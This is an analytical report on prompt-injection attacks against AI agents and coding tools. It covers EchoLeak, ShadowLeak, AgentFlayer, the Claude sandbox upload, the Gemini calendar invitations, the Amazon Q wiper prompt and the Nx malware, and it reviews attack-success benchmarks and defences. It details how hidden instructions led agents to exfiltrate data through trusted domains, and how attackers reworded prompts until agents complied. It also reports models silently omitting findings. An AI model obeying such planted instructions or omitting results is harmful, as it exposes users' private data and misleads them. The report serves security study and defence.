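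If the Teams service hadn't been on the approved list of image sites, the image would have failed to load, but the attacker could still have used an ordinary link and hoped for a click. *Trust No AI (2024)* describes a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July, and six months later Aim had a version that didn't require a click.

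The attack was "zero-click" in that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question on the right subject. Accounts differ on how much the attacker could get. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss describes Copilot digging into internal files. But a statement from his company, quoted in SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, refers to the most sensitive data in "the current LLM context", meaning the conversation and the passages already retrieved. The narrower description fits the steps above better. The attacker could get the most sensitive data that the employee's question happened to bring up, but couldn't browse the company's files freely.

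Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, according to Gruss. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft fully repaired the flaw on its own servers in May. Both companies made the flaw public on June 11. Gruss called five months very long for a repair of this sort and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

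The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* rates it 7.5, or high, based on a serious loss of confidentiality but no damage to the data or the service. Neither score measures how often anyone used the flaw.

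No one has reported an attack that exploited the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure said no one had exploited it in the wild, and a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with it before it affected customers. Microsoft was in the best position to check because it ran the servers, but it also had an interest in finding nothing, and outsiders can't repeat the search.

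Reddy and Gujral's study describes the attack clearly but doesn't independently confirm it, because they worked from public accounts and did not reproduce it. EchoLeak caused no confirmed breach, yet they call it the first case in which someone used prompt injection to steal data from a live product, and contrast it with earlier attacks that had caused no confirmed breach. Willison's view is more convincing. He saw EchoLeak as a longer variant of an attack that researchers had already carried out on a dozen products, and thought Aim's new term for it, "LLM scope violation", was unnecessary.

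### ShadowLeak and the view from the server

At launch, Deep Research could do less damage than Operator, but by June 2025 users could connect it to Gmail. Once connected, it had access to private data, read messages from strangers and opened web pages, so it met all three of Willison's conditions.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, shows the result. The attacker sends an email that looks like a message about a company restructuring but contains instructions in text too small or too pale to notice. Later the user asks Deep Research for a report on the day's emails. The agent reads the attacker's message together with a genuine one from the personnel department. Without the user seeing, it takes an employee's name and home address from the genuine email and opens a page on the attacker's server with those details in the URL.

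It took Radware several attempts to get this far. When the hidden text plainly told the agent to send personal data to an outside address, the agent refused. It refused again when the text claimed that the user had asked for the transfer. In other runs it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The attack became reliable only after Radware presented the transfer as a routine office check and had the agent encode the details, so that they no longer looked like personal data when the request went out. The agent's training therefore did give some protection, but the attackers could keep rewording the email until it failed. (How often such attacks succeed across many attempts is a question for the next section.)

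Radware's main point was that in ShadowLeak the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the agent's browsing tool ran. The stolen details travelled to the attacker without passing through the company's network, so inspecting all of the company's traffic would have shown only an employee using ChatGPT. In EchoLeak, the employee's own program requested the image, so the request began on a machine that the employer could monitor.

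| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a work question | Asked Deep Research for a report on emails |
| What carried the data | The address of an image in the answer | The address of a page the agent opened |
| Where the request began | The user's program | OpenAI's servers |
| What the user could notice | At most a broken image | Nothing |
| Who could have detected it | The employer or Microsoft | OpenAI |

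The contrast is real, but in EchoLeak's case it was probably smaller in practice than Radware suggests. The employee's program contacted a Microsoft address, and an office that uses Teams contacts Microsoft constantly, so the employer's security staff would have had to pick out one odd request among those. Radware also wrote that it saw no restrictions on the agent's browsing comparable to those on images. By its own account, however, many of the early requests failed, probably because OpenAI had some restriction in place, although it didn't stop the attack.

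Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on September 3. The attack became public on September 18, when Paganini (2025) covered it in *ShadowLeak*. Radware presented it as a proof of concept and reported no victims. The same page promotes Radware's product for protecting agents, which is a reason to discount its more dramatic wording. The existence of the flaw is better supported, since OpenAI fixed it.

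After OpenAI tightened its rules on links with attached data, Radware's *ZombieAgent* described new ways of getting data out of ChatGPT. One variant planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, so that ChatGPT would follow them again in later chats. According to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data*, Radware reported the problems in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed them on December 16.

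### Three more ways in and out

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to a user's other accounts. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an ordinary-looking document that contains instructions in tiny white text. When the user uploads it and asks for a summary, ChatGPT instead searches the user's Google Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use to log in to services, and puts them into the address of an image. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) excerpts a report in which the attack starts when someone shares the document to the victim's Google Drive, though Bargury says the victim could also upload it.

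Zenity's first version failed because ChatGPT refused to load an image from Zenity's server. OpenAI knew that images could carry data out, so ChatGPT checked each image's address before loading it. But the check accepted images stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where any customer can store files and get a log of requests for them. Zenity moved its image there and read the keys in the log. As with Teams in EchoLeak, an attacker could receive data through a trusted company's address.

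The keys were in a demonstration account, as OODA Loop's *A single poisoned document could leak secret data via ChatGPT* notes. But the OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the event as one in which someone exploited ChatGPT "to cause harm". Anyone who measures real harm by counting entries in such databases will therefore include some demonstrations. The OECD entry also reports that OpenAI has mitigated the weakness.

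Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found another way to get private data out of Claude. Anthropic lets Claude write and run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that the sandbox has network access by default on certain plans. Anthropic limited that access to a short list of sites, mostly for downloading software packages. In *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger pointed out that the list also included Anthropic's own service for developers, where any customer can store files.

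In his demonstration, the user asks Claude to summarise a malicious document. Hidden instructions in the document tell Claude to save the user's latest conversation as a file and upload it to Anthropic using the attacker's login key, so the file appears in the attacker's account. The transfer involves only sites that Anthropic had approved, including its own. The approved list did not restrict whose account Claude could use on those sites. Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account, which would block this upload without removing any feature the user needs.

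The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, then failed for a long time because Claude treated the visible key as suspicious. He eventually got it past the model again by surrounding the instructions with harmless material. He reported it on October 25, 2025, and the ticket was closed within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of security reports. On October 30 Anthropic reversed this and called the closure a mistake in its process. Rehberger's post mentions no technical fix, but it cites Anthropic's documentation, which already warned of such leaks and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. That advice is hard to follow for users who hand Claude a task so they can do something else.

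*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a company called Prompt Armor used the same route to get data out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office files. No victim is known in either case. The repetition suggests that closing the ticket delayed Anthropic by more than five days, or at least that Anthropic hadn't applied the lesson to its next product.

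Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. The victim only had to ask Gemini about upcoming events for it to read the title along with the rest of the calendar. Depending on the settings, an invitation from a stranger can appear in a calendar before the owner accepts it.

Google had tried to contain such attacks by dividing the assistant into parts. The part that reads the calendar could not start the part that controls household devices. Only a central model could do that, and it received only the output of each part. But the calendar part's output included the meeting's title. The planted instructions told the central model to wait for an ordinary reply from the user, such as a thank-you, and then act. By then the user seemed to have made a new request.

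The three researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. Several made Gemini take unwanted actions without stealing data, such as deleting appointments, switching on a boiler and opening the windows of a flat. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps, which gave attackers ways to extract data. Opening a web address in the browser could reveal the user's location or send the attacker data from emails and calendar events, and opening a Zoom meeting sent the attacker live video of the user. The researchers carried out all the attacks in their own accounts and homes.

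The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days, and said it deployed its defences to all users before the paper appeared. These included classifiers for suspicious text, stricter handling of web addresses and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. Google thanked the researchers in its statement for describing "theoretical" techniques, although they had filmed the attacks working on its live product. It also described its response as high-priority.

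### Whether it matters that no one was robbed

A sceptic could accept all five demonstrations and still think they prove little, because the researchers controlled the victim as well as the attack. A criminal who emails strangers doesn't know whether the inbox is connected, whether the user will ask the right question or whether anything worth stealing is within reach. Ordinary phishing already gets people to hand over passwords with less effort. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that the industry often rates the risk as low, partly because such attacks have rarely been seen in practice.

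In their own risk assessment, the researchers use their demonstrations to argue that the threat is serious. They rate 73% of the threats to Gemini users as high to critical, using a method adapted from the car industry. It multiplies impact by likelihood, where likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks score 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for needing modest expertise, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for needing only the victim's email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare and 2 for relying on a routine question. The average is 2.5, which is above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

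All six scores measure how easy the attack is, not whether anyone wants to carry it out or has done so. An attack could be rated "very likely" on such a scale even if nobody intended to attempt it. The 73% is a reasonable estimate of exposure, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will happen.

Still, the sceptic assumes that because no victims are known, there were none. These attacks leave victims very little evidence. EchoLeak kept the attacker's email out of the sources Copilot listed, and ShadowLeak sent the data from a server the victim couldn't inspect. Someone whose stolen API key is later used in a break-in has no particular reason to suspect a document he asked an agent to summarise months earlier.

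Suppose a theft of this kind has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of being noticed, traced to the injection and made public. If 35 had happened, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. With 100 thefts it would be 13%, and with 300 about 0.2%. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence against theft on a mass scale, but almost no evidence against thefts from a few dozen well-chosen targets. A different detection rate would change these results, and nobody outside the companies knows the true rate.

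A criminal can't control a victim's setup or questions, but he can open his own account with the same product, rework the email until it succeeds there, as Radware did, and send it to thousands of people. Most recipients won't have connected their inbox or won't ask the right question, but Nassi and colleagues point out that each additional target costs the attacker almost nothing.

The demonstrations also tested products that people were using at the time, whereas an academic attack on a model in a laboratory may fail against the real service. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google each spent weeks or months on repairs, which they probably would not have done for attacks that worked only in a demonstration. Similar flaws kept coming back. Copilot leaked data through an email in 2024 and again in 2025, ChatGPT leaked data again after the ShadowLeak fix, and the method Rehberger found for getting data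 out of Claude reappeared in Cowork. This pattern suggests that the flaws were not isolated mistakes, because repairing those should have made the next flaw harder to find in the same place.

ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* reports the agency's warning that breaches from prompt injection could exceed those from SQL injection in the 2010s if developers assume the same kind of fix will work. This is a forecast by an agency whose job is to warn people, and it rests on an analogy. The analogy is fair in at least one respect, because SQL injection also needed a large number of careless websites before it was worth criminals' time. Many companies were still only experimenting with agents in 2025, according to Gruss, so criminals had fewer connected inboxes to target than they are likely to have later.

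## How often prompt injection succeeds and what the defences achieve

Many of the attacks that researchers tried on Deep Research and Claude failed, though some succeeded. Labs and outside testers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. If testers plant 500 malicious emails and the agent obeys five of them, the rate is 1%.

### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

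An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chances. In practice, they aren't independent. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, Anthropic gave results for Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. In coding tasks, a single attempt succeeded 0.7% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 17.5% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 75%.

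The gap makes sense if some situations are much easier to attack than others. If Shade had no chance in 82.5% of the test scenarios and a 4% chance per attempt in the rest, a single attempt would succeed 0.7% of the time on average (17.5% of 4%). With 200 attempts, Shade would break nearly every weak scenario and none of the others, for a success rate of about 17.5%. The real pattern is surely messier, partly because Shade adapts after failed attempts. Still, even when the average success rate is low, there can be a few situations in which a patient attacker is almost certain to succeed.

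An attacker can also target many people once each. If he emails 10,000 users of an agent that obeys such emails 1% of the time, he can expect 100 victims on average. Because the agents all run the same model, their failures may be correlated, so one email may fool far more than 100 of them and another may fool none.

### Measurements from 2025

Before the August 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The agent ran in autonomous mode, which skips most confirmations. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that a person can't see, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. An agent that stopped for confirmations would presumably have done better, but Anthropic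 chose the cases, and they can't show how the agent would handle other attacks.

For the November release, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with a program that combines known attack techniques and gets 100 attempts at each web environment. Of the attacks that the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the August safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The August safeguards had more than halved the rate in the earlier test, but they hardly helped in this one. The 1.4% is a share of individual attempts, so the share of environments in which the attacker got through at least once could be much higher.

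Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a much larger public test from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The agents had simulated tools and worked in 44 scenarios. In one, participants had to trick an assistant with access to medical records into disclosing another patient's file. The organisers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. Participants got every model to carry out every type of forbidden behaviour.

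Instructions hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of cases, and direct requests in the chat succeeded in 5.7%. The direct requests are closer to jailbreaking, since the person typing is the attacker. The organisers calculated the combined rate of 12.7% by dividing successes by user sessions, while dividing by attempts gives about 3.4%. Both figures are valid, but comparing one lab's rate per session with another's rate per attempt will produce a misleading ranking.

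Gray Swan then made a benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rate against that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. These rates are far above the 1.4% for the browser because Gray Swan had selected strong attacks and the last two figures count repeated attempts.

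A second Gray Swan competition added the condition that the agent had to hide the harmful action from the user in its reply, as well as carry it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

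The success rates Dziemian and colleagues report are probably not an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, although they describe them that way. The rates average over all participants, including beginners and people trying out bad ideas, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably succeed more often than the average. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and real attackers seldom know that much.

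### Measurements from 2026

The rates for Anthropic's models then fell a long way. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which the attacker gets 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. The comparison comes from Anthropic, whose model did best, though an outside firm designed the test.

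The improvement wasn't steady. For Opus 4.6, which came between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, VentureBeat reported a success rate of zero in coding. But when the model used a computer through its screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.5's worst results on that kind of test were 28.6% and 14.3%. Either the newer model was weaker or the test had become harder. A harder test is plausible, since Anthropic had promised stronger attacks after Opus 4.5 scored zero in one of its modes. The computer-use percentages are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests the test had only 14 scenarios, so 14.3% would mean two of them.

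The browser tests show most clearly how much the success rate depends on the attacks used. By 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, so the company replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* includes results for old and new models against these stronger attacks.

| Anthropic's browser test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
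|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 set cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, program combining known attacks | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, attacks by professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
| 2026, attacks by professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Prompt injection succeeded 1.4% of the time against the model in one test and 16.7% in another that used stronger attacks, with safeguards from the same month. Other changes, including a new grading method and longer reasoning by the model, may account for some of the difference but seem unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise. The 1.4% therefore depended partly on the attacks used, which a reader in November 2025 could reasonably have missed.

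The latest result of zero successful attacks should be read with the same caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the test covered 129 browser scenarios. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a test of 129 would still include none of the vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. This assumes the 129 are typical of what users encounter, but attackers will look for atypical ones.

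At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, independent researchers from Zenity demonstrated prompt injections against five AI browsers and extensions, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. They made the Claude extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge and add files to the user's Google Drive. They had the most trouble with Google's Gemini in Chrome, and Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw they reported. These demonstrations don't measure how often attacks succeed, but they show that a 0% test result doesn't mean an agent is immune.

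Labs are even harder to compare because they publish different things. VentureBeat compared recent safety documents and found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings, some with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks through connectors. Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, but that isn't evidence of how well the model resists attacks. In the 2026 competition paper, Gemini 3 Pro fell for 16% of a set of proven attacks, against 45% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed into the chat, as in the 2025 competition.

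### The defences and what they cost

Labs train models to resist prompt injections by showing them examples and rewarding them for refusing to comply. Anthropic plants the attacks in simulated web pages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training another model to invent them. This attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the browser agent against it, and the attacker revises its text after seeing the agent's reasoning and actions. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the Atlas agent against such attacks.

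A model trained to resist prompt injection may ignore a project file that the user wanted it to follow, or leave out information it has found. In two simulated tests, early versions of Opus 4.5 failed to report invented search results that were unfavourable to Anthropic's safety work and an invented note about how to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company. Anthropic concluded that both omissions were most likely side effects of its measures against prompt injection. These are only two cases, but an agent that omits findings without telling the user is unreliable for research.

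Filters, such as the classifier that missed the EchoLeak email, block suspicious text or warn the model about it. Their main drawback is false alarms, which add up because most text is harmless. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack and a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages (both figures are invented). The filter will flag about 100 harmless pages for every real attack. Blocking those pages makes the agent fail at ordinary tasks, while asking the user about them teaches the user to ignore the warnings. Attackers who adapt their text to a filter have also defeated published ones, including some whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded.

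Claude in Chrome now also has a classifier that compares each action the agent plans with the user's request and blocks the action if the two don't match. It can catch an agent that starts forwarding emails when the user asked for a summary. Harmful actions that resemble the task are harder to detect. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message makes it mark a critical deadline as read. Marking emails as read is a normal part of sorting an inbox. A stricter classifier would stop more of these attacks, but also more of the steps that users expect an agent to work out for itself.

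Requiring users to confirm actions slows the agent down and prevents them from leaving it alone with a long task. By default, the 2026 version of Anthropic's browser agent approves actions that the classifier rates as safe, though users can choose manual approval instead. Automatic approval avoids relying on tired users who approve everything, but it also loses the check from alert users who would have noticed something odd.

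All of these defences depend on a model or a person judging correctly. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a research design from 2025, instead limits what the agent can do after it has read untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in her inbox and forward it to her accountant.

1. One model sees only her request. It writes a short program that searches for the invoice, looks up the accountant in her contacts and sends the invoice to that address.
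2. A different model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns only the pieces of information that the program asks for.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from and checks it against fixed rules before every action.

A hidden order in the plumber's email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. The order could still corrupt an answer, for example by giving a false amount. The larger drawback is that the agent must plan before it reads, so it struggles with requests like "deal with this letter", where the letter determines what to do. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules will often interrupt the user. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a related Microsoft design, FIDES, which controls where information can flow.

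Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is simpler, because it is a guideline for developers and requires no new software. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these powers unless a person supervises it:

- processing untrusted input,
- access to private data or sensitive systems,
- changing things or communicating with the outside.

This rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but "changing things" also covers deletions. Deep Research had all three powers in the ShadowLeak attack. To comply, OpenAI could have let it read only emails from known senders, which would have made its reports incomplete, or made it ask the user before opening web pages, which would have meant dozens of questions in half an hour. The rule most restricts the products people most want, because a useful personal assistant needs all three powers. The rule also leaves some risk,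 since an agent with only two of the powers can still give its user false information that a stranger planted.

Dziemian and colleagues favour limits of this kind as well as training, because the same attacks worked on many models. In their benchmark, between 44% and 81% of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models.

### What the labs told users

Anthropic was fairly open about the risks when it began its pilot, publishing the 11.2% success rate and writing that some vulnerabilities remained. It looked for testers whose work wasn't safety-critical and advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical information. In November, when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it wrote that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

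Fortune (2025) reported that soon after OpenAI launched Atlas, researchers showed how a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate its agent. On December 22 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that agent mode increased exposure to it. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check each confirmation and avoid broad requests such as telling it to handle all their email. The post did not say how often attacks on Atlas succeeded.

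The comparison with scams is a serious argument for release. Email has never been free of phishing, and hardly anyone thinks it should have been withheld until phishing was eliminated. Anthropic also argued that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of real browsing, so a limited pilot would uncover attacks it would otherwise miss. Other companies were already releasing browser agents, so users would face prompt injection whether or not Anthropic released one. OpenAI argued that continuous automated testing would find many attacks before criminals did and make the rest harder to carry out.

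Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to see how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner warned against using AI browsers at all. The comparison with scams is also weak, because different people are fooled by different things, while every user of a product has much the same model. In the second Gray Swan competition, a single template that presented the task as a simulation worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

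Warnings don't reach everyone at risk. A client whose bank details are in someone else's inbox never agreed to let an agent read them. Users who follow OpenAI's advice to stay logged out also give up much of what Atlas was designed to do.

Willison's standard of complete protection seems too strict, because it would rule out most software that handles email. A pilot with 1,000 informed volunteers was defensible with an attack success rate of 11.2%, especially since the agent asked for confirmation by default. The case for opening the extension to every paid plan in December 2025 was weaker. By then Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate, but that figure came from a program that combined attacks the company already knew, and the stronger attacks of 2026 got past the same generation of safeguards about one time in six.

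## Tampered software that gave orders to coding agents

Defences against prompt injection deal with text that an agent finds in a web page, an email or a file. In July and August 2025, attackers instead altered software that programmers install, so that it would start a coding agent on the programmer's machine and give it a request. The agent can't distinguish such a request from one its owner typed.

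### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It uses Claude models, according to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis of the August attack by the security firm Wiz. Programmers can add it to the Visual Studio Code editor as an extension, whose source code is public. On July 17, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension without noticing that it contained an outsider's code. This code called Amazon's separate command-line agent, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). Its prompt told the agent to return the computer to a "near-factory state" and delete the user's cloud resources.

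The intruder got in through the service that tests proposed changes. When someone proposes a change to a public project, an automatic build often runs the new code to test it. AWS's build service held an access token (a password for programs) for the extension's code repository. AWS (2025) explained that a proposed change could include code that read this token from the build machine's memory. AWS had given the token permission to change the repository as well as read it, so the intruder could add code without anyone accepting the proposal.

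Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the next steps from public logs. On Sunday, July 13, the intruder put the prompt in a backup file. Twenty minutes later, the intruder changed the packaging script to copy this file into the extension, but only when building a version for release, so tests of other builds would have found nothing. Michael Bargury of Zenity told The Stack that the attacker was sophisticated. The intruder made the attack sound easier, claiming to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter", a remark repeated in SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). AWS's explanation is more informative, but Bargury said he still hadn't seen the change that extracted the token. The Stack also reported that AWS appeared to be deleting traces of the intruder's activity from GitHub.

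AWS has not disclosed how many people installed the tampered version. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations covers every version since the extension's launch. Version 1.84.0 was current for about 31 hours, according to Zenity's timestamps, and iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* notes that it reached users' systems automatically. BeyondMachines cites an estimate of tens of thousands of exposed developers, based on the extension's popularity, not a download count.

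AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the malicious code's failure to a syntax error. Tenable's entry on the flaw, *CVE-2025-8217*, adds that the code ran whenever the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the agent. This could explain why nobody reported a deletion, even though The Stack reported that the faulty prompt was visible on customers' machines. The intruder claimed to have made the prompt defective on purpose, to see whether AWS would admit to bad security. That may be true, but someone who had botched a real attack might say the same.

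Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist, objected that AWS couldn't know that no customer had lost anything. The prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the customer's computer, which AWS couldn't see. This would be a strong objection if AWS had relied only on the lack of complaints, but a syntax error is better evidence because it would stop the same code on every machine, and anyone with a copy of 1.84.0 can check for it.

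AWS handled the disclosure less well. It replaced the tampered version on July 19 but did not publish a bulletin until the evening of July 23, after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* had broken the story. According to SC Media, the bulletin said someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change. That wording was misleading, because AWS had already shipped the code. On July 25, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code and told customers to remove every copy of version 1.84.0. Kevin McLaughlin, a journalist at The Information, wrote that AWS had failed the test if the intruder wanted to see whether Amazon would own up.

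Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI was only "the bait" and that the real problem was the leaked credential. He seems right about the cause, because anyone able to add code to the extension could have added an ordinary program that deleted files, without relying on an agent that might refuse or misunderstand. AWS (2026) later disclosed the same weakness in four of its other repositories, where badly configured build filters could have given an outsider administrative permissions. Researchers demonstrated access to one of them, and nobody had planted bad code in any of the four.

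### The Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects. Programmers install it about six million times a week from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. On August 26, attackers published altered versions that searched each machine for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is Nx's account of the attack, and OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces the project's hour-by-hour advisory.

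The break-in began with an automatic check on the titles of proposed changes. The check pasted each title into a command, so someone could make the build machine run other commands by putting them in a title. Nx added the check on August 21, and someone pointed out the flaw on X that night. The team removed the check from the main branch the next day, but older branches in the same repository still had it. On August 24, the attacker apparently used one of these branches to start Nx's publishing process with altered instructions. Those instructions sent out the token Nx used to publish to npm.

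Strumpflohner wrote that the malicious packages were available for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, put it at just over five. The advisory's timeline supports the shorter figure for Nx itself, from 6:32 to 10:44 p.m., but two minor packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx, but had an Nx editor extension that downloaded the latest version of the package whenever the editor opened, to check the version number.

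On a victim's machine, the malware worked roughly like this:

1. It collected login tokens for GitHub and npm, along with any passwords stored in the settings that programs read when they start.
2. It looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's command-line agent. Snyk reports that it started whichever it found with their safeguards off, and asked them to search the disk.
3. The agent was supposed to write a list of files that might contain secrets. The malware then read those files itself.
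4. It created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded everything there, where the attacker and anyone else could copy it.

The agents therefore did reconnaissance, and some versions of the prompt told them not to open the files. Wiz found three versions in the main package. The first was an open request for files connected with cryptocurrency wallets and keys, the second was presented as part of an authorised security test, and the third was presented as an ordinary search for configuration files. The second version's wording backfired, because agents visibly refused requests that mentioned such testing.

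### How much the agents contributed

GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked passwords, and Wiz both analysed the uploaded data. Their counts differ because each collected a different part of it.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims in the first wave | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with at least one secret |
| Secrets leaked in the first wave | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |
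| Victims with an agent installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Result of the agents' search | Data stolen in under a quarter of cases | List written on 95 of 366 systems |
| Private repositories exposed afterwards | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

GitGuardian counts each repository as one compromised system, but this is only approximate because some users ran the malware more than once. Neither firm could count the machines on which the malware gathered secrets but failed to upload them.

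About 26% of the agents in GitGuardian's data wrote the list. GitGuardian suggested that many of the others had refused, and called this a potentially valuable, if unintended, security control. Wiz found that refusals explained only some of the failures. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, Amazon Q behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Other searches failed because the owner had run out of credit or had not set up the agent properly. Many agents followed the malware's instructions but searched only Nx's own folder, and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

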